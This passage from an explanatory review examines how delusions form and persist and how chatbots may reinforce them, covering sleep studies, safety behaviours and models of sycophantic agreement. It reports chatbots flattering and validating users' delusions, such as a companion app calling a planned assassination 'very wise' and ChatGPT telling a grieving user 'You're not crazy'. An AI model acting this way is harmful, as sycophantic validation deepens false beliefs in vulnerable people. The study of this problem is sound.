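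The largest study also gives the belief-updating theories little support. In *A Computational Analysis of Abnormal Belief Updating Processes*, Croft, Teufel and colleagues (2022) gave two beads tasks to about 3,360 people aged 24 whom researchers had followed since birth. Of these, 125 had frequent or distressing psychotic experiences. After the researchers adjusted for intelligence, social background, trauma and other differences, these 125 people did not significantly differ from the others in how soon they decided or how strongly they reacted to contrary evidence. The main difference was that they made noisier decisions on one task. They were also more likely to have a very high expectation of change, but Croft and colleagues found this only in a secondary analysis and considered the evidence weak.

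This suggests that general cognitive difficulties or differences in background explain at least some of the earlier findings. But only 59 people in the study had delusions, and many of those with psychotic disorders had never sought help, so it is weaker evidence about severe delusions. General cognitive ability also doesn't seem to explain all the findings. Baker's result remained after the researchers controlled for it, and Murphy and colleagues found no clear relationship between psychosis proneness and working memory. Confusion about a game is also unlikely to explain a belief that lasts for years.

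### Can one belief be fixed while others keep changing?

A person could also be too fixed about one belief and too changeable about others that depend on it. Suppose that Ruth is 99% sure that her employer is stealing. If he is, she thinks there is a 5% chance that he has bribed the auditor. She also thinks that an honest auditor would miss a theft only 1% of the time and would never report a theft that had not happened. The auditor then finds nothing wrong, which leaves three possibilities:

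No theft: 0.01 × 1 = 0.0100

Theft and an honest auditor: 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0094

Theft and a bribed auditor: 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495

Dividing each number by their total shows how confident Ruth should now be. Her confidence in the theft falls only from 99% to about 85%, but her confidence that the auditor took a bribe rises from about 5% to 72%. She has applied the rules of probability correctly to what she already believed, so the fault lies in how she became 99% sure of the theft. She would seem to have changed her mind very easily to a psychologist who asked only about the auditor, but hardly at all to one who asked only about her employer.

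This could explain why patients readily revise their guesses about dates or beads but not their delusions. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* found something similar in 693 people who played both a card game and a game in which a partner decided how to share money. In the sharing game, more paranoid people were less certain how their partner would behave but more rigid in believing that the partner meant them harm. In the card game, they chose more randomly and stuck more to bad cards.

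But perceptions can be too fixed, just as abstract beliefs can. Katthagen and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned to expect a tone whenever they saw a particular image. As the tone became fainter and rarer, people who heard voices were more likely than others to report hearing it when it was absent, so they relied too much on their expectations even in perception. How fixed a belief is may depend less on how abstract it is than on how many of the person's other beliefs rest on it. Ruth can change her mind about the auditor and still think that her employer is a thief, but if she stopped believing in the theft, she would also have to give up the bribe, the "second ledger" and months of her own reasoning.

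## How does self-regulation break down?

In experiments on belief updating, researchers give people evidence and measure how they respond. In daily life, people have to find the evidence themselves and decide when to stop thinking about a question and sleep. Self-regulation here covers sleep, arousal (how calm or keyed up someone is), attention, time spent on an idea, asking other people what they think, and noticing how sure one is. These matter most for epistemic instability when a belief disrupts them and the disruption then strengthens the belief. Lost sleep, avoidance and overconfidence can each create such a loop.

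### Lost sleep and paranoia

Suppose Irene thinks coughing strangers are signalling to one another, and she lies awake listening for footsteps. The next day she is tired and anxious, so more of what she hears seems threatening, and she has more to be afraid of that night. Excitement can start the same loop, as when a man works until dawn because he thinks he is close to a great discovery. Researchers can test whether lost sleep strengthens odd experiences by having people sleep less.

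Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupting Sleep*, asked 68 healthy volunteers to sleep only four hours a night for three nights one week, and as they liked for three nights in another. About half had the short nights first. Wrist monitors suggested they averaged 5 hours 15 minutes in the short week and 6 hours 58 minutes in the normal one. After the short nights they reported more paranoia (by 0.38 standard deviations), more disorganised thinking (0.64) and more hallucinations (0.87), though all stayed in the normal range. The effects on paranoia and hallucinations were larger in volunteers who had reported more of them beforehand. Short sleep didn't reduce the number of beads volunteers asked to see before deciding in the beads task, so hasty decisions are unlikely to explain how lost sleep leads to paranoia.

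Low mood is a better explanation. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through something else. Short nights raised paranoia by 1.57 points, of which 1.45 seemed to come through depression:

1.45 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 92%

Anxiety also explained 92%, and stress 99%. These shares overlap because the researchers tested each factor separately. Poorer working memory explained only about 5%, which was not significant. Volunteers rated their mood and their paranoia in the same session, so the analysis can't show that the low mood came first.

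Grandiosity did not change. Reeve and colleagues suggest that people who feel low are unlikely to develop grand ideas about themselves, so losing sleep may affect someone who is elated differently. Earlier experiments that kept people awake without any sleep also had mixed results for paranoia. It rose among 25 volunteers after 56 hours awake, but not among 24 students after one night without sleep.

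If lost sleep contributes to paranoia, treating insomnia should reduce paranoia. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, randomly assigned 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 UK universities to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy or to usual care. After ten weeks, the course had reduced insomnia by 1.11 standard deviations, paranoia by 0.19 and hallucinations by 0.24. Better sleep accounted for 58% of the effect on paranoia and 39% of the effect on hallucinations.

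The researchers also tested whether changes in paranoia explained the effect on sleep. Sleep at week three accounted for 30% of the effect on paranoia at week ten, whereas paranoia at week three accounted for only 3.8% of the effect on sleep. This seems to favour sleep as the cause, but by week three the course had changed sleep about four times as much as paranoia (0.61 standard deviations against 0.15). With so little change in paranoia, the comparison can't show much about how reducing paranoia affects sleep.

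Half the students dropped out, more of them from the treatment group, but the benefits remained under several assumptions about the missing students. The course also raised mania scores by 0.31 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the questionnaire asks about cheerfulness and self-confidence, which could rise when people simply feel better.

Neither study tested people who had sought help for delusions, and much of the evidence about patients is observational. In one group of patients described in *Towards an Integrative Account of Potential Mechanisms*, depressive symptoms accounted for about 80% of the link between insomnia and later hallucinations. Everyone interviewed for *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* recalled losing more and more sleep before their first episode, but early psychosis could have kept them awake. This explanation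 is less plausible for the children in *Role of Inflammation in Short Sleep Duration Across Childhood and Psychosis*, among whom those who persistently slept least had 2.5 times the odds of a psychotic disorder at age 24. The same genes or home circumstances could have caused both the short sleep and the psychosis, though.

### Avoiding the evidence

When Irene takes back streets to avoid strangers and nothing bad happens, she is relieved and credits the back streets. Psychologists call precautions like this "safety behaviours". Less obvious ones, such as avoiding eye contact on a train, let people enter places they fear without learning that they would have been safe anyway.

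Suppose Irene is 90% confident that there is a plot, which is odds of 9 to 1. She thinks the plotters would attack her on half of her walks down the main street, but on only 2% of her walks through the back streets. After five walks without an attack, her odds would be:

Main street: 9 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.28, or 22% confidence

Back streets: 9 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 8.1, or 89% confidence

Her reasoning is correct in both cases, but her precautions have made five safe walks almost worthless as evidence.

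*Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Bradley and colleagues, 2016) tested whether giving up such precautions weakens a delusion. Thirty patients spent about half an hour in virtual trains and lifts that gradually filled with people. The researchers encouraged half of the patients to keep using their usual precautions and the other half to drop them, for instance by walking up to passengers and staring at them. Average conviction in the delusion fell from 80% to 47% in patients who dropped their precautions and from 79% to 68% in those who kept them. Adjusted for patients' initial conviction, the difference was 22 percentage points, but with so few patients it could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 41. Both patients and researchers also knew who was in which group, and the researchers measured conviction only on the same day.

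A larger trial did not find the same advantage. Freeman, Lister and colleagues (2023), in *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy*, gave 80 patients four sessions of one of two treatments. One group practised going without their defences in a virtual shopping centre, and the other relaxed in places such as a virtual beach. Conviction fell from 78% to 52% in the first group and from 79% to 57% in the second, and the difference was not significant. The relaxation group also gave up about as many of their everyday defences as the first group, so the trial couldn't establish whether giving them up matters. The results suggest that confronting a fear may not be the only way to weaken it, but the trial had no untreated group, so nobody knows how much patients would have improved without treatment.

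*Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders* (Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic, 2026) studied the loop in daily life. For a week, 64 patients received ten phone prompts a day about their suspicions, mood and precautions. When patients were more suspicious than usual, they tended to take more precautions by the next prompt, and taking more precautions tended to be followed by more suspicion. Both effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.16 and 0.13), and an unmeasured factor could have contributed to them.

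The study doesn't support the idea that relief reinforces the belief, since patients felt worse after taking precautions. But the prompts were nearly 80 minutes apart on average, so any brief relief might have passed before the next one. Avoidance can also protect a belief without bringing relief. Irene would learn just as little from the back streets if walking there made her feel worse.

### Too sure to check

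People mostly check the things they are unsure about. Suppose Ruth could ask the firm's accountant whether the "second ledger" exists. The conversation would be awkward, which she counts as a cost of 2, whereas wrongly accusing her employer would cost her 50. If the accountant's answer would settle the matter, asking saves her on average:

If she is 70% sure: 0.3 × 50 = 15

If she is 99% sure: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

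Someone who is 70% sure of a belief should ask another person about it, but at 99% asking no longer seems worthwhile. If their confidence is misplaced, they see no reason to have the conversation that could correct it.

"Cognitive insight" is the ability to step back from one's interpretations and consider that they may be wrong. Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, and his colleagues published a questionnaire to measure it in 2004. The score is a person's willingness to reflect on their own judgement minus their certainty in it. Patients with psychosis scored lower than other psychiatric patients. But the questionnaire doesn't measure whether someone's certainty is justified, and people with poor insight may not describe themselves accurately.

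In memory experiments by Moritz and Woodward, patients with schizophrenia tended to be more confident than healthy people when they were wrong and less confident when they were right. Patients' confidence is therefore a poorer guide to which of their memories they should check, which is a different problem from general overconfidence.

These findings don't show that misplaced confidence causes delusions, or even that it stops people from checking. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people with delusion-like traits still wanted more information. Checking also helps only if the answer could count against the belief. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who later recalled of his psychosis, "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it answered that mania usually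 involves a loss of insight, and praised him for checking in.

### A search for a dead brother

All of this can happen within a few days. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant, and had never had psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using the chatbot GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

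She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics and a medicine to help her sleep. After seven days in the hospital, she went home free of delusions.

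Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred, and talked with it at length about their relationship. Three months after the first episode, she slept little because of air travel and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back on the antipsychotic and recovered after three days in hospital.

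| Event | How it might fit a loop | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep deficit on call | Lost sleep made odd ideas more convincing | Her job cost her the sleep, so no belief was needed to start the loop |
| Second sleepless night | Hope of finding her brother kept her awake | The stimulant or the start of mania kept her awake |
| Persisting after the chatbot's warnings | She was too sure to take the warnings seriously | Grief made her want to keep trying |
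| Recovery in hospital | Sleep and treatment broke the loop | The antipsychotic or the lack of a stimulant was enough |
| Relapse after air travel | Lost sleep restarted the loop | She was off the antipsychotic and back on the stimulant |

The avoidance loop fits Ms. A's case least well, because she was looking for something she wanted, not hiding from something she feared. But the chatbot told her that a door was "waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm". If she accepted this, she would blame a failed attempt on the wrong rhythm and keep her belief, much as Irene keeps hers by taking the back streets.

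Pierre and colleagues read the chat logs and concluded that the chatbot clearly helped form the first delusion. They say the second arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests the chatbot may not have been essential. An outside neuropsychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. A single case can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, because nobody can rerun that night with the stimulant but no chatbot, or with the chatbot after a good night's sleep. The relapse doesn't help much either, since her medication, chatbot use and sleep had all changed by then. The case also can't show how many other people have had a similar night and been fine the next day.

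### Which comes first?

Beliefs can disrupt self-regulation. Schönig and colleagues' patients took more precautions after becoming more suspicious. *Sleep and circadian difficulties in schizophrenia* (Freeman and Waite, 2025) quotes a patient who needed pills to sleep because he "was so convinced that my life was coming to an end". An exciting belief can also take time away from sleep or friends. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, but it is a viewpoint article and does not test the idea.

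The evidence that lost sleep comes first is better for mild paranoia. Reeve and colleagues decided which week their volunteers would sleep less, so existing paranoia can't explain the difference between the weeks. Freeman and Waite think that in psychosis, too, the effect runs mainly from sleep problems to symptoms, although they accept that sleep problems and psychotic experiences make each other worse and share some causes. A study cited in *Neurocognitive consequences of adolescent sleep disruptions and their relationship to psychosis vulnerability* found that sleep trouble came before most psychotic symptoms, but that for paranoid delusions the link ran both ways.

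Mania and some drugs can each cause sleep loss, certainty and grandiose beliefs at the same time. Shah and Morrin describe a patient who took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours in six nights, talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

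The order of events is a poor guide to the cause in cases like his. Some chatbot users who became deluded also remember losing sleep first, but a manic episode can shorten someone's sleep before anyone notices a strange belief. What happens once a suspected cause is gone is more informative. Shah and Morrin's patient eventually recovered without antipsychotics while staying off psychedelics, which fits their diagnosis of a drug-induced episode. If he became manic again without taking drugs, bipolar disorder would be a better explanation.

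## How could a chatbot produce or reinforce it?

Researchers who think chatbots contribute to epistemic instability mostly blame several features that work together over a long conversation. They disagree about whether the conversation changes the person's beliefs, a train of thought that runs through both person and chatbot, or the person's sense of what is real.

### From odd invoice numbers to a second ledger

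Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, tells a chatbot that her firm's invoice numbers jump from 4117 to 4163 and asks whether that is strange. There could be an ordinary explanation, such as another office using the numbers in between, but the chatbot replies that she has a sharp eye and is right to be concerned.

Training on human ratings makes sycophantic replies like this likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters, like everyone else, favour information that supports what they already think. The company may want replies that are good for users in the long run, but it trains the model on quick approval, which is easier to collect. The paper compares this to judging a scholar's contribution by counting citations.

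Ruth then asks where the missing money could have gone, although nothing so far shows that any money is missing. The chatbot predicts its next reply from the conversation, which now includes her assumption and its own encouragement. Its only information about the firm is what she has typed. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) gives the example of asking the chatbot Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude responded as if the story were true and suggested steps such as hiring a lawyer.

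Two days later, Ruth starts a new conversation about an unexplained bank charge. The chatbot's memory feature has saved a note that she suspects her employer, which the software adds to her question. The reply connects the charge to the missing money. Without the note, she would probably have got an answer about bank charges.

She asks how such a scheme would work. The chatbot explains fluently that firms hiding income often keep a second ledger and need a friend at the bank. Models learn to write plausible text, and they can sound just as confident when they are wrong. The new details make the theory easier to picture but less likely to be true as a whole. Suppose there is a 30% chance of theft, a 50% chance that a thief would keep a second ledger, and a 20% chance that a thief with a second ledger would have help at the bank:

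0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%

Ruth should be a tenth as confident in the full story as in the theft alone, but she finds the full story more convincing because everything in it fits together.

Finally, the chatbot writes that it is worried about her and that it sees the pattern too. Ruth now feels that two of them have noticed the theft. People often check what is real in this way. Osler describes asking whether her partner can also hear a ringing noise, in case it is only her tinnitus. Her partner can listen for the noise, but the chatbot has no access to the accounts, so its agreement only repeats Ruth's suspicion. Expressions like "I see" and "I'm worried" hide this, because people normally use them to report their own experiences.

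Such claims of feeling may matter less than they seem to. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study that used general-knowledge questions. How far people's beliefs shifted depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. Ruth might trust a chatbot just as much if it seemed intelligent but claimed no feelings, though the finding may not apply to her suspicion about her employer, which is more personal than a quiz question.

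### Turning the features up and down

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues call features like these "dials" because companies and sometimes users can adjust them. The dials include memory, tone, reply length and speed, the sound of a synthetic voice and the randomness of the model's word choice. In their theory, the dials change the "precision" of the chatbot's testimony, meaning its weight relative to the user's existing beliefs.

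Suppose Ruth thinks that €2,000 is missing and the chatbot suggests €10,000. If she gives her own estimate a weight of 3 and the chatbot's a weight of 1, her new estimate is:

(3 × 2,000 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 4 = €4,000

If weeks of warm conversation, in which the chatbot remembers everything she says, raise its weight to 5:

(3 × 2,000 + 5 × 10,000) ÷ 8 = €7,000

The same suggestion moves her estimate by €2,000 in the first case and by €5,000 in the second.

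A chatbot may also gain influence by being right about other things, such as tax rules that Ruth can look up. A source that was always wrong would soon lose its influence. Morrin and colleagues cite an older computer simulation in which decision-makers had to judge how far to trust an adviser. They were more likely to form false, certain and incorrigible beliefs when the adviser's trustworthiness was inconsistent.

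Morrin and colleagues predict that, with the same chatbot settings, people whose dopamine activity is raised, for instance by drugs for Parkinson's disease, should become convinced faster, and people taking antipsychotics that block dopamine should become convinced more slowly. The other theories don't make this prediction. Ms. A relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic and restarting a stimulant, which is consistent with the prediction, but she had also lost sleep.

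Most of the proposed effects of the dials are still hypotheses. They will be hard to test separately because sycophancy comes from training, tone and memory together. Even if the theory is right about weight, it mainly explains how far a conversation moves someone, and explains less about why the conviction might last for months afterward.

### A loop between two partners, or one delusion across both?

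*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for two people sharing and reinforcing the same delusion. Dohnány and colleagues use it for a loop in which Ruth's suspicion makes the chatbot's replies more suspicious, which in turn make her more suspicious. Their theory predicts that the chatbot's replies will change along with Ruth's messages. It also suggests that wiping the conversation and the chatbot's memory should slow the process, even if Ruth starts again with the same belief.

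They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia, who had noticed that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. When the chatbot's message was more paranoid, the simulated user's next message tended to be more paranoid too (a coefficient of 0.37). The user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

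The simulation supports only half of the theory. It shows that a chatbot's replies can become paranoid in response to a user's messages, but not that those replies would reinforce a person's paranoia, because the user was also a language model, which writes whatever fits the conversation so far. A real worker might have found the replies absurd, or asked a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. They also suggest that people with psychosis are at greater risk partly because they jump to conclusions, but hasty decisions on the beads task are almost unrelated to how severe a person's delusions are.

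Osler proposes a closer connection between person and chatbot. She builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook and consults it whenever he goes out. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, since it does for him what other people's brains do for them. Osler thinks that the more a person trusts a tool, personalises it and keeps it within reach, the more their thinking is spread across the person and the tool. In her view, if Otto used a chatbot that invented a museum and "reminded" him that he loved it, the false memory would belong to Otto and the chatbot together.

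A chatbot can also act as a companion, which a notebook can't. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin from the Star Wars films, and a court later heard that he was psychotic. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him she still loved him. According to Osler, Chail used Sarai to work out his plan and to affirm his identity as an assassin, so his delusion was distributed across the two of them.

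Osler's theory suggests that chatbots could make people more likely to act on their delusions. Bleuler's patients who believed they were generals never tried to command anyone, perhaps because nobody around them treated them as generals. Sarai, however, treated Chail as an assassin. Osler calls this idea speculative, and we can't tell from one case what Chail would have done without Sarai. Some people act on delusions without such encouragement, as Carl does when he interrogates his wife.

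It is also unclear what calling the delusion *distributed* adds. A chatbot could supply the details, remember the plan and encourage Chail while the delusion remained entirely his. If the delusion were spread across him and the chatbot, taking away the chatbot should remove part of it, as losing the notebook would remove part of Otto's memory. Morrin and colleagues report that a break from the chatbot may weaken conviction in some cases, but in others the delusion persists. Osler thinks much of her argument holds even if readers reject the theory of distributed thinking, because chatbots would still influence people's memories and sense of who they are.

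### When the world itself seems different

These theories are mainly about what people believe. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that long conversations with a chatbot may also change how people experience reality. We normally experience the world as shared, partly because other people keep adding to and correcting our view of it. A chatbot seems to offer another point of view but largely adapts to the user's own. The user can then move into a private world while feeling that she still lives in a shared one. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift", to distinguish it from the "epistemic drift" in beliefs that Morrin and colleagues describe.

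Ruth might never decide that her employer is a thief, but the office could come to feel like a place where people hide things, and the chatbot like the only one who shares her world. A questionnaire about her beliefs would not detect this change. This also makes the theory hard to test, because researchers would need to distinguish existential drift from loneliness or low mood. Chatbots also do more than reflect the user, and Osler herself accepts that they draw on a shared body of human writing. A chatbot could therefore bring Ruth back to the world she shares with others by suggesting that another office had used the missing invoice numbers.

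Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, focus on what they call "ontological dissonance", a conflict between how a chatbot appears and what it is. Its language implies that someone is there who understands and remembers, but on their view there is nobody. Most people deal with this conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. Someone who is lonely or grieving may instead be in a "double bind", in which every option has a drawback. She can keep the relationship only by ignoring what the chatbot is. If she treats it as a tool, she loses the relationship, and logging off feels like abandoning a friend.

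This could explain why reminders that a chatbot is a machine often fail. In an exchange that Brosnahan and Lipińska wrote as an illustration, a user feels that a chatbot understands her. It says that it does not understand things as people do, and later mentions that it follows guidelines. She concludes that it is "restricted" and takes its denial as evidence of a hidden mind. Chatbots can also mislead people about what a chatbot is in conversations unrelated to feelings. When a user asked one why it had got a calculation wrong, it answered that it had been "lazy and overconfident".

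If Brosnahan and Lipińska are right, a clumsy chatbot should be safer than a fluent one that agrees just as often, because it never seems like a person. Interrupting the conversation should also help more than disclaimers do. However, their argument is philosophical and they did not test it on users. The finding that perceived intelligence matters more than perceived consciousness is also some evidence against it. Some delusions are not about the chatbot. One Canadian man became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after ChatGPT repeatedly praised his ideas, and he could have believed this while thinking of ChatGPT as a machine.

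His case appears in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, where the psychiatrists Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip distinguish between judging that something is real and feeling that it is. In schizophrenia, they write, people often lose the feeling. They still recognise the world but no longer feel fully part of it. Hudon and Stip suggest that immersive conversations with a chatbot could weaken this feeling too. The user may also experience a "collapse of alterity", in which the chatbot no longer seems separate from the user's own mind, or seems unusually attuned to it.

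Hudon and Stip combine this with the older idea that psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. A chatbot that is available all night can reduce someone's sleep and replace the people who would have disagreed with her. They therefore propose testing whether the effect of chatbot use depends on vulnerability. For example, an extra hour of use each night might raise suspicion by 1 point on some scale in most people, but by 4 points in people with a history of trauma.

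Even if researchers found this pattern, heavy use could be an early sign of illness rather than a cause, since someone already frightened may stay up talking to a chatbot for reassurance. The comparison with schizophrenia is also uncertain, because most reported cases of AI-associated delusion lack that disorder's other typical features. Hudon and Stip offer their ideas as possibilities to investigate and make no causal claim.

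Studying people who use an honest chatbot would help to separate theories about beliefs from theories about experience. Suppose Ruth talked for six hours a day to a chatbot that never flattered her and got its facts right. She should be fairly safe if the danger comes from validation, but she might still lose touch with reality if it comes from replacing the people who share her world. Researchers could test this by varying the hours of use and the amount of agreement separately.

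More than one theory could be right, because the reported cases may differ in kind. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists four possibilities: a psychotic illness that merely takes its content from AI, psychosis brought on by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, an overvalued idea strengthened by flattery, and a mood disorder with delusions about AI. The review concludes that existing reports aren't enough to reliably tell these apart.

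### People who are not ill

Chatbots may also unsettle people who never become deluded. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) uses "philosophical vertigo" to mean a loss of firm ground with three components: people become unsure what kinds of beings exist, they no longer agree on whom to trust as a source of truth, and everything feels urgent and full of meaning, as if a huge change were about to happen.

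Pollak and colleagues propose that people can reach this state privately, through their own conversations with chatbots, or publicly, through news of deepfakes, advertisements for artificial companions and arguments about whether machines are conscious. The theory therefore predicts effects even on people who have never used a chatbot. They also expect that coming to believe AI has a mind will shake older people more than younger people, who grew up with talking software and may have less to revise.

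Their explanation of the private route draws on anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work on how invisible beings come to feel real. Some charismatic Christians practise for months before God's voice seems to come from outside their minds, because at first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately. Users can then publish what they have written with it and find others with similar ideas, as people in online "spiral" communities do. Some members trace their awakening to April 2025, when OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But nobody has established how many people were affected, and the effects of two changes made in the same month would be hard to separate.

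Philosophical vertigo may be too broad an idea to test. Pollak and colleagues treat both doubt and confident proclamations as possible symptoms, so it is hard to see what public reaction to AI would count against it. Some of the doubt is also reasonable. Experts disagree about what language models are, so a person who becomes less certain about machine minds after reading their arguments may be responding well to evidence rather than showing epistemic instability. Pollak and colleagues also rely on the unproven assumption that these milder effects lie on a spectrum with clinical delusions.

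### Is a chatbot different from a flatterer, a cult or an online forum?

Machines have long appeared in delusions. Nielsen and Osler mention James Tilly Matthews, who, according to an account published in 1810, believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. They think delusions about AI are mostly old kinds of delusion with new content. But unlike Matthews's loom, which existed only in his mind, Ruth's chatbot actually answers her.

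People can answer and agree too, but a human flatterer usually wants something. If Ruth knew that a colleague wanted a favour, she could discount his praise. Dohnány and colleagues note that people typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, so she may not discount a chatbot's praise enough.

Ruth's chatbot develops whatever ideas she brings to it, at any hour, whereas a cult mostly spreads its leader's ideas, and a recruit has to find the group and adopt its beliefs. As Osler says in Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket". Pollak and colleagues still see a similarity between chatbots, gurus, cults and controlling partners, because all can combine intimacy, unequal power and less contact with outsiders who might disagree. But a cult has means of control that a chatbot normally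 lacks, such as taking a member's money or turning her friends against her if she leaves.

Members of an online forum have their own lives and opinions, so they may support Ruth's theory for a while, then quarrel over it or lose interest. A conversation with a chatbot always centres on her. Morrin and colleagues add that a company can change how a chatbot behaves for all its users at once, which gives the company an influence over private conversations that no forum moderator has.

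Most of these are differences of degree. The one most likely to be a difference in kind is the source of information. A flatterer, a cult member or a stranger on a forum has some independent contact with the world, while a chatbot may have no information about Ruth's life except what she tells it. Osler thinks this will remain a problem even if companies reduce flattery, because a companion that demanded proof of every personal remark would be useless. Access to Ruth's files would help the chatbot check the invoice numbers, but not whether her employer's silence at lunch was hostile.

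A therapist may also hear only the patient's side of a story, but can still ask what else might explain it. Ruth's chatbot could have done the same by asking about the gap in the invoice numbers on the first evening. A chatbot's dependence on what the user tells it is therefore less worrying than the possibility that it may also have learned to agree.

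## Can agreement alone mislead a careful reasoner?

Ruth's chatbot agreed with her, but it also remembered her suspicions, invented details and was there every evening, so we can't tell from her story what the agreement did by itself. Kartik Chandra and colleagues isolated agreement in a mathematical model, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user weighs every reply by Bayes' rule, the odds calculation in the working definition. They conclude that even she can become almost certain of something false. This happens often if she is sure the chatbot is impartial, but rarely if she has accurate expectations about chatbots.

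### A conversation in four steps

Suppose Maya is unsure whether the flu vaccine is safe, which in the model it is. Each round of her conversation has four steps:

1. Maya voices an opinion, which the model draws at random from her current belief. If she is 60% confident that the vaccine is dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety. If the vaccine were dangerous, the chance would be 2/5.
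3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever would most raise Maya's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random.
4. Maya updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot has no plan to persuade her of either view. It only validates what she said last.

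Maya starts at even odds, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1 and counted in how many the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point. They chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily but say the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them.

A "naive" user treats every reply as impartial. A fact pointing to danger is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. A fact pointing to safety divides them by 1.5. Her confidence therefore depends only on how far one kind of reply is ahead of the other:

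11 more replies for danger than for safety: 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 to 1, or 98.9%

12 more replies for danger than for safety: 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, or 99.2%

With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of replies point to danger, and the chance that they ever get twelve ahead is below 1%. Sycophancy changes this by making the replies depend on what Maya already thinks. If half the replies are sycophantic, the share pointing to danger is:

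At 50% confidence in danger: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 45%

At 60% confidence in danger: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%

At 80% confidence in danger: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%

At first, Maya will probably drift towards the truth. But a single reply pointing to danger raises her confidence in the falsehood to 60%, and beyond that point the replies support it more often than not. By this reference's own calculation, about 31% of naive users would eventually become 99% confident in the falsehood.

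### Made-up facts and selected facts

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true facts, and they made the user "informed", meaning aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic but unsure to what degree.

| Sycophantic replies | User | How often the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| May be made up | Naive | More often as π rises, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
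| True but selected | Naive | Less often, but still more as π rises, even at π = 0.1 |
| May be made up | Informed | Far less often, but above the impartial level when π is 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
| True but selected | Informed | Far less often, but above the impartial level when π is 0.2 or more |

At π = 1, the replies carry no information about vaccines, so by symmetry a naive user has a 50% chance of becoming certain of the falsehood. Her first opinion strongly affects the outcome but doesn't determine it. By the same kind of calculation, a user who first says that the vaccine is dangerous becomes certain of it about 74% of the time.

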